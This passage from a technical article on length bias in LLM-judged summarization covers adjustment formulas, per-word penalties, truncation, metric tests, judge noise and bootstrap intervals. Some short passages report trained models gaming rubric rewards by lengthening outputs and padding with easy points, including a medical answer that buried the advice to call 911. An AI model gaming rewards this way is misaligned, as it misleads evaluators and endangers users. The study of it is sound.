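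Guo and Vosoughi concluded that a straight line was too simple to describe how summarization metrics vary with length. They used a Bayesian network to estimate how likely each score is for a given combination of system, article length, reference length and summary length. The network divides each length into ten groups and learns from the data how scores differ between the groups, so the relationship between length and score can take any shape.

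For each summary, the network makes two predictions. The first, ŝ_g, is the expected score at the summary's actual length. The second, ŝ_r, is the expected score if the summary were as long as the reference. The adjusted score is

adjusted score = s − α · s · (ŝ_g − ŝ_r) / ŝ_g

where α sets how much of the estimated effect to remove. Suppose a summary scores 0.40, and the network expects 0.42 at its actual length and 0.35 at the reference's length. Removing the whole effect (α = 1) lowers the score to 0.33, while removing a quarter of it lowers the score to 0.38.

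Guo and Vosoughi tried nine values of α from 1/16 to 16 on 14 metrics, and compared the resulting rankings of 14 systems with human raters' rankings. On average, agreement improved the most when α was 1/4, with a gain of 0.1 in Kendall's τ. At 1/16 the gains were smaller, but agreement didn't fall for any metric. Ordinary linear regression worked best at α = 1/2 and improved agreement less.

This suggests that removing the entire estimated effect goes too far, as one would expect if longer summaries are often better. But other evaluators shouldn't copy the one-quarter figure. Guo and Vosoughi picked it because it did best on the same ratings they used to measure the improvement, and those ratings covered only 100 articles. The raters also judged coherence, which is different from completeness. None of the 14 metrics used a language model to check a list of key facts, so the right share of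 the effect to remove from such a judge's scores could be higher or lower.

### Dividing instead of subtracting

Dividing a score by length gives the number of key facts per word, which strongly favors short summaries. *SCURank* (Wang, Lin and Kao, 2026) used a milder version to choose good summaries for training a small model. GPT-4o-mini split about nine candidate summaries of each article into single facts, and a program grouped the facts with the same meaning. Each fact's weight was the size of its group, so facts that many candidates mentioned counted more. A summary's score was the total weight of its facts divided by the square root of its length in tokens.

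With a square root, a summary twice as long needs 41 percent more weighted facts to keep the same score. With plain division it would need twice as many. The evaluator doesn't have to choose a charge in points, but does have to choose the power of length to divide by, and the result is just as sensitive to that choice. Here are the invented systems' key facts divided by different powers of length in words:

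| System (invented) | Key facts | Divided by cube root of length | Divided by square root of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1.82 | 0.82 |
| B | 12 | 1.93 | 0.77 |
| C | 14 | 1.90 | 0.70 |

C leads on the plain count, B leads with the cube root, and A leads with the square root. Small models trained on summaries selected by *SCURank*'s method did better than those trained with rival selection methods on most of the measures Wang, Lin and Kao used for news articles. That supports the method as a whole, but it doesn't show that the square root is the right correction for length, because the method also differs from its rivals in how it identifies important facts.

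### Charging for facts the reader wanted

The evaluator faces the same choice when subtracting a fixed penalty for length. The table applies two such penalties to the invented systems, with no penalty at 200 words.

| System (invented) | Words | Recall | Charge of 0.05 per 100 words | Charge of 0.10 per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| B | 240 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
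| C | 400 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

C ranks first at the lower penalty and last at the higher one. B ranks first once the penalty exceeds 0.0625 per 100 words, and A ranks first once it exceeds 0.125. At about six characters per English word, including the space, the HealthBench Professional penalty is about 0.018 per 100 words and the HealthBench Hard penalty is about 0.047, so C would rank first under both.

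The higher penalty overcorrects if its purpose is to remove judge error. C's summary is 280 words longer than A's, so the penalty lowers C's score by 0.28 relative to A's. That is more than C's 0.25 lead in recall, which came entirely from stating five more key facts, since the judge makes no mistakes in this example.

The lower penalty can also remove some deserved credit. Suppose the judge mistakenly gave 0.01 of credit for every 100 words. C's extra 280 words would then account for 0.028 of its lead over A. The penalty of 0.05 per 100 words would remove 0.14, which is 0.112 more than it should. That excess is worth more than two key facts that C really stated.

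That may be what the evaluator wants. With 20 equally weighted key facts, each is worth 0.05, so with a penalty of 0.05 per 100 words, every 100 extra words must add at least one key fact to keep the score from falling. With a penalty of 0.10, they must add two. Some readers may want at least that many, while a lawyer relying on a case summary might read another 300 words to learn of a single ruling. An evaluator can ask readers how much more they would read for one more key fact and set the penalty accordingly. The adjusted score then measures how useful the summary is to those readers, and it can differ from recall even if the judge is perfect.

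An estimated slope can't determine the right length penalty. It measures how much a score tends to rise when models write more, and readers may value the added facts more or less than that. If longer summaries gain recall quickly because they contain many important facts, the slope is steep and the penalty is large, even though the extra length may be most worthwhile in these summaries.

A single per-word penalty may also suit some documents better than others. A summary of a lawsuit with ten important rulings needs more words than a summary of a lawsuit with one, and a fixed penalty lowers the score of every summary that covers all ten. Moving the length at which the penalty is zero from 200 to 400 words would raise every system's score on the longer case by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. The evaluator would have to lower the per-word penalty to change how the score weighs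 facts against words on that case.

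## Choosing a length control and testing it

Any of the three invented systems can rank first, depending on the length control, so an evaluator should choose the control before seeing the scores. The choice depends mainly on how people will use the summaries. The evaluator then has to test the metric, because a length control doesn't stop the judge from crediting facts the summary lacks or overlooking facts it contains.

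### Matching the control to the use

When a product has a fixed space for a summary, such as a phone notification or a box on a results page, the main control should be a limit stated in the prompt, in the unit the product uses, because writing to that length is part of the task. To check the limit, the evaluator can cut overruns where the product would cut them and compare recall before and after. A large drop means that the model often runs over and loses facts that readers need. If the product shows only the opening of a longer summary, truncation should be the main control instead.

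In a record such as a lawsuit summary or a hospital handover note, omissions can be very harmful. A tight limit would force out facts the reader needs, and a per-word penalty would lower a system's score for including them. A generous limit scaled to the length of the source is better, because it prevents copying but leaves room for every key fact. The evaluator should report recall of vital facts separately, since a summary with a high total can still have one dangerous omission. The evaluator can also cut the record off early and check whether the vital facts have already appeared. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a model trained on medical checklists whose answer to an emergency took 2,165 characters to reach the advice to call 911.

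When an evaluation compares how models behave by default, a word limit would change the behavior under study. The main control should instead be a length-adjusted score, which uses every summary as the model wrote it. The evaluator should publish this score next to plain recall and average length. Length matching is a good check because it doesn't assume that length has the same effect on every model. If the two methods produce different leaders, as they did for the financial research agents, the evaluator should call first place unresolved.

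A training reward needs the strictest control, since training reinforces whatever raises the score. In early experiments for *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), research plans grew much longer. The researchers then let the model reason at any length but penalized final plans that exceeded a strict limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that responses grew without bound when the researchers removed their length penalty.

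A limit doesn't stop a model from filling the allowed space with easy points. To check for this, the evaluator can have the original and trained models write to the same length, then ask a judge that hasn't seen the rubric to compare them. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two such judges preferred the original model's medical answers in 66 and 94 percent of pairs. The trained model wrote about four times as much, so a comparison at equal length would show how much of that preference was due to content.

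### When the order changes

The table collects the invented systems' scores under each control. The charges are zero at 200 words.

| Scoring method | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, uncut | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 | C, B, A |
| Recall, cut at 120 words | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 | A, B, C |
| Recall, cut at 200 words | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.40 | B, A, C |
| Recall, rewritten to 120 words | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 | B, then A and C tied |
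| F1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.54 | B, A, C |
| Charge of 0.05 per 100 words | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.60 | C, B, A |
| Charge of 0.10 per 100 words | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.50 | B, A, C |

B leads in four of the seven rows, but counting rows is a poor way to pick a winner because an evaluator could give A another win by adding a row with a larger length penalty.

Comparing the rows is more informative. C loses its lead under most of the controls, so the lead depended on its extra length, although the extra facts were real.

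C's two scores at 120 words suggest that it can write concisely but doesn't by default. A developer could probably fix this with a better prompt. B scores higher than A in every row except the cut at 120 words, so a reader can prefer B for most purposes, but not for a preview that ends after 120 words.

Even when the order does change, the change may be due to chance. In the rewritten summaries, B leads by only one key fact on one document. Before explaining why two rankings differ, an evaluator should check that the gaps between scores are larger than the noise.

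### Metrics that fail simple tests

A metric that seems sensible can still respond poorly to a summary's content. In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) tested a wide range of metrics on reference summaries of scientific papers, using 50 documents from each of four collections. They added up to five sentences from unrelated documents, or rebuilt each summary one sentence at a time. They also had a language model lengthen or shorten the summaries by about 50 percent without changing the content, or rewrite them for a different audience. No metric passed all the tests it should have passed.

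One of the metrics, Persona Recall, measures recall of the key facts that a particular reader would need. The table shows the rank correlation between the amount of alteration and the score for two judge models.

| Alteration | Expected change in score | Llama-3.3-70B | Prometheus-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentences added | Fall | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Summary rebuilt sentence by sentence | Rise | 0.45 | 0.09 |
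| Same content, longer | None | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same content, shorter | None | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Prometheus, the smaller judge, did badly. Its scores hardly tracked how much of a summary was present as it was rebuilt from nothing to the complete text. It also scored longer rewrites higher and shorter ones lower, which is consistent with length bias. Llama scored both kinds of rewrite lower than the original, perhaps because rewriting lost some content.

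Some of the expectations don't suit a recall metric, though. Unrelated sentences should lower precision but leave recall unchanged, so Llama's correlation of 0.20 is arguably a pass. Prometheus passed by the study's standard, but its lower scores suggest it missed facts once the text was longer.

The correlations of 1 and −1 are also weaker evidence than they seem. The tests of longer and shorter rewrites appear to compare two versions, and with two points a rank correlation is always 1 or −1 unless the scores are equal. BLANC, another metric in the study, had a correlation of 1 for longer rewrites even though its score changed by less than 5 percent. Persona Recall changed by more than 5 percent on both tests with both judges, which is better evidence of a problem. But 5 percent is a fixed threshold, and a judge's scores might vary by that much on unchanged text.

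Averages can also mislead when the set of summaries changes with length. ROUGE scores tended to fall as Cachola and colleagues rebuilt the summaries sentence by sentence. If the reference is the complete summary, each added sentence should instead increase the overlap. The scores may have fallen because one-sentence summaries are complete at the first step, while only long summaries reach the later steps. Comparing each text with its own altered version avoids this problem.

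The same study had 20 people choose between summaries written for their own questions. No metric agreed with their choices much better than chance, and Persona Recall did slightly worse than chance with both judges. Passing tests like these is therefore a minimum requirement. The evaluator still has to check that the list of key facts matches what readers want.

### A test for any metric

An evaluator can run a similar test on any metric by writing down the correct result for each altered text in advance. The table lists these results for B's summary, which has 240 words, 20 claims and 12 of the 20 key facts. Suppose the judge is perfect and the source has 3,000 words and 250 claims, including all the key facts.

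| Input | Recall | F1 | Recall with charge of 0.05 per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's summary, unchanged | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Copy of the source | 1.00 | 0.15 | −0.40 |
| Empty summary | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 96 words of off-topic padding with 8 claims | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 96 words of vague on-topic padding with no claims | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| One key fact deleted (12 words) | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
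| Cut at 200 words (17 claims) | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Cut at 120 words (10 claims) | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The copy of the source and the empty summary test the formula more than the judge. The copy correctly gets a recall of 1.00, so the evaluator should also score it with the chosen length control applied. Under a 120-word cut, for example, it should score the same as the first 120 words of the source. The empty summary scores 0.10 under the length penalty only because it is short, and the evaluator may want to remove that score. For F1, the program has to return 0 for the empty summary instead of dividing by zero claims.

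Off-topic padding is easy to take from another document. On-topic padding needs more care, because a vague restatement can state a key fact by accident. The evaluator can have a model write background, empty transitions and statements that come close to a key fact without stating it, then have a person check the padding against the list of key facts. On-topic padding is worth testing because the padding experiment on financial reports left it out. If padding raises recall, the judge is crediting facts that the summary doesn't state. Requiring the judge to quote the words that state each fact is a better remedy than penalizing every summary for its length.

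To delete a key fact, the evaluator has to remove every passage that states it. Recall should then fall by that fact's share of the total weight, and the other verdicts should stay the same unless a deleted passage also supported them. When Wang and colleagues deleted the answers to 27 questions, the score fell on 20 of them with DeepSeek as the judge and on 22 with GPT-6-luna. *MetaRubric* (2026) also tests rubric rewards by removing required evidence and checking whether credit remains.

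A deletion test can fail because of a bad rubric as well as a bad judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes edits to a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. A rubric that gives so little weight to the most important recommendation would fail the test even with a perfect judge.

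With truncation, recall should never fall as the cutoff moves later, and the verdicts on facts stated before the cutoff shouldn't change. F1 can fall, because a later cutoff also includes more unmatched claims.

### Setting the tolerance

Real judges don't return exactly the same scores every time, so the evaluator has to decide how large a change counts as a change. One way is to judge the same n texts twice with the same prompt and calculate the standard deviation s of the differences between the two scores. If the texts haven't changed, the average difference should fall within

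± 1.96 × s / √n

about 95 percent of the time, provided that the errors are independent and the judge doesn't drift. For a small n, the multiplier should be a little larger.

Wang and colleagues judged 100 reports a second time and estimated a standard deviation of 4.1 points for a single score. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 4.1 × √2, or 5.8 points. The tolerance is therefore about 11 points for one report, 2.1 for an average over 30 reports and 1.1 for an average over 100. Deleting a key fact worth 5 points wouldn't reliably show up in one report's total score, so the evaluator should look at the verdict on that fact.

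A result within the tolerance doesn't prove that padding has no effect. If a gain of more than 1 point would be unacceptable, the whole confidence interval for the gain has to lie below 1 point. At this noise level, that takes at least 130 texts, or more if the measured gain is above zero.

The judge's scores can also drift between rounds. In the second round, the 100 reports scored 1.8 points lower on average, although one part of the prompt was also worded slightly differently. The evaluator should therefore have the judge rescore the unchanged texts in the same batch as the altered ones, in random order. If a language model rewrote the altered texts, a paraphrase of about the same length is a useful extra baseline.

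The tolerance from one study may not suit another. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts and then repeated the comparison without changing anything. The overall score moved by about 1 point, but the outcome changed on 21.2 percent of the prompts. Most of the changes canceled out. Between the first two runs, the outcome moved toward one model on 56 prompts and toward the other on 49.

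When the judge gave its verdict without reasoning, repeated runs disagreed on 5.6 percent of prompts. But the score was 4.1 points lower than with the standard judge prompt, and the judge called many more ties. A judge can be very consistent under one set of instructions and still give different answers under another, so each judge prompt needs its own repeat runs.

Judging against a list may be more stable. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual questions with lists as answers, reports that five rounds of scoring gave averages within 0.0017 of one another on a scale from 0 to 1. For each of the three models checked, 86 to 90 percent of the 9,045 answers got the same score every time. Small variations still matter when systems have close scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, repeated its judgments ten times and found uncertainty about as large as typical gaps between neighboring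 models.

Repeating each judgment and taking the majority verdict reduces the noise but can be expensive. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that it took 11 judgments on average for the majority verdict to have a 95 percent chance of matching the majority verdict of 50. Those judgments were choices between two answers, and yes-or-no judgments about clear key facts may need fewer repeats.

### An interval for the gap between systems

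The tolerance covers variation in the judge, but the result also depends on which documents are in the test. A paired bootstrap estimates that uncertainty by drawing new test sets from the existing one:

1. For each document, subtract one system's recall from the other's.
2. Draw documents at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original set. Some documents will appear more than once and others not at all.
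3. Average the differences in the sample.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as the 95 percent interval.

Pairing matters because some documents are hard for every system. Suppose B's recall averages 0.04 higher than C's on 100 documents, each system's recall has a standard deviation of 0.20 across documents, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. The paired interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.07. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would give an interval of −0.02 to 0.10, and B's lead would look uncertain because that interval includes zero.

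The same method can test whether a length control changed the gap between two systems. For each document, the evaluator subtracts the gap with the control from the gap without it, then bootstraps these differences. This is better than checking whether a lead lost significance under the control, since the two gaps might be almost the same size.

If several documents concern the same lawsuit or news event, the evaluator should draw them as a group. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) does this with 154 test cases based on 24 source tables. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, drawing whole groups made the intervals 11 to 27 percent wider than drawing individual comparisons.

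The extra uncertainty depends on the average group size m and on ρ, the correlation between differences within a group. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) multiplies the required number of test items by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With groups of five documents and a correlation of 0.2, the evaluator needs 1.8 times as many documents for the same precision. Even a large test may not separate systems with similar scores. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, the analysis could not separate five or six of the nine neighboring pairs among the top ten models.

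*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals based on the normal distribution when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. The bootstrap doesn't fully solve the problem of small test sets, because 20 documents may not include the kinds on which a system fails. The bootstrap also doesn't account for drift that affects all of one system's scores in the same run, so the evaluator should mix the systems' summaries when sending them to the judge.

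### Human and model summaries under controlled conditions

Even a careful comparison can leave length uncontrolled. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on documents ranging from Chinese novels to EU laws. People ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66 to 90 percent of cases. They rated the human summaries as more informative and more faithful to the facts, but found those by GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent.

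The models might have seen the published human summaries in training, so Liu and colleagues had 81 people write 120 new ones without AI, following the same instructions as the models. The human lead in informativeness grew in all five collections. For science news, it went from 0.34 to 0.43 points on a five-point scale.

The prompt also made some difference. In tests on 120 documents, human summaries won on informativeness 71 percent of the time with the standard prompt, 75 percent when the models received a one-sentence prompt, and 66 percent when the models first listed the main claims. Source length mattered more. On science news, the human lead in informativeness was 0.18 points for the shortest third of papers and 0.54 points for the longest third.

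The prompts set no word limit, and the human summaries were shorter relative to their sources. People therefore found the shorter summaries more informative, the opposite of what length bias would predict. A length penalty would probably widen the human summaries' lead. A word limit might narrow it by making the models' summaries more selective.

The result seems to conflict with the study by Fang and colleagues, in which judges rarely chose human summaries of about 100 words. But the models, documents and judges were all different, so length alone can't explain the contrast. An evaluator could test the effect of length by giving each model the human summary's length as a limit and comparing the results with those for unrestricted summaries. A list of key facts would also help the evaluator measure recall, which isn't the same as a rating of informativeness.

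### What to publish

Readers can interpret a controlled score only if they know what the control did. An evaluator should publish:

- The exact limit and its unit, including what counts as a word and whether headings and citations count. "At most 120 words, counting anything between spaces and excluding citations" is clear enough for someone else to apply.
- The rule for overruns, such as cutting at the last full sentence, rejecting the summary or allowing one retry.
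- The distribution of lengths for each system before and after any cut. The median and the 10th and 90th percentiles show much more than an average.
- The share of each system's summaries that the evaluator cut, and separately the share that stopped because the model ran out of tokens.
- Scores with and without the control, on the same documents, with an interval for each important gap. If there are several limits, each needs its own scores. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* keeps its short and long reports separate, partly because it generally scores the short ones by hand and the long ones automatically.
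- The full prompts for the summarizer and the judge, with model versions, settings and dates.
- The results of judging unchanged text again. Yorke recommends giving both the change in the overall score and the share of individual outcomes that changed, for every judge setup.

If the license allows it, the evaluator should also release the summaries, the key facts and the individual verdicts. Another researcher could then apply a different word limit or length penalty without running the systems again.
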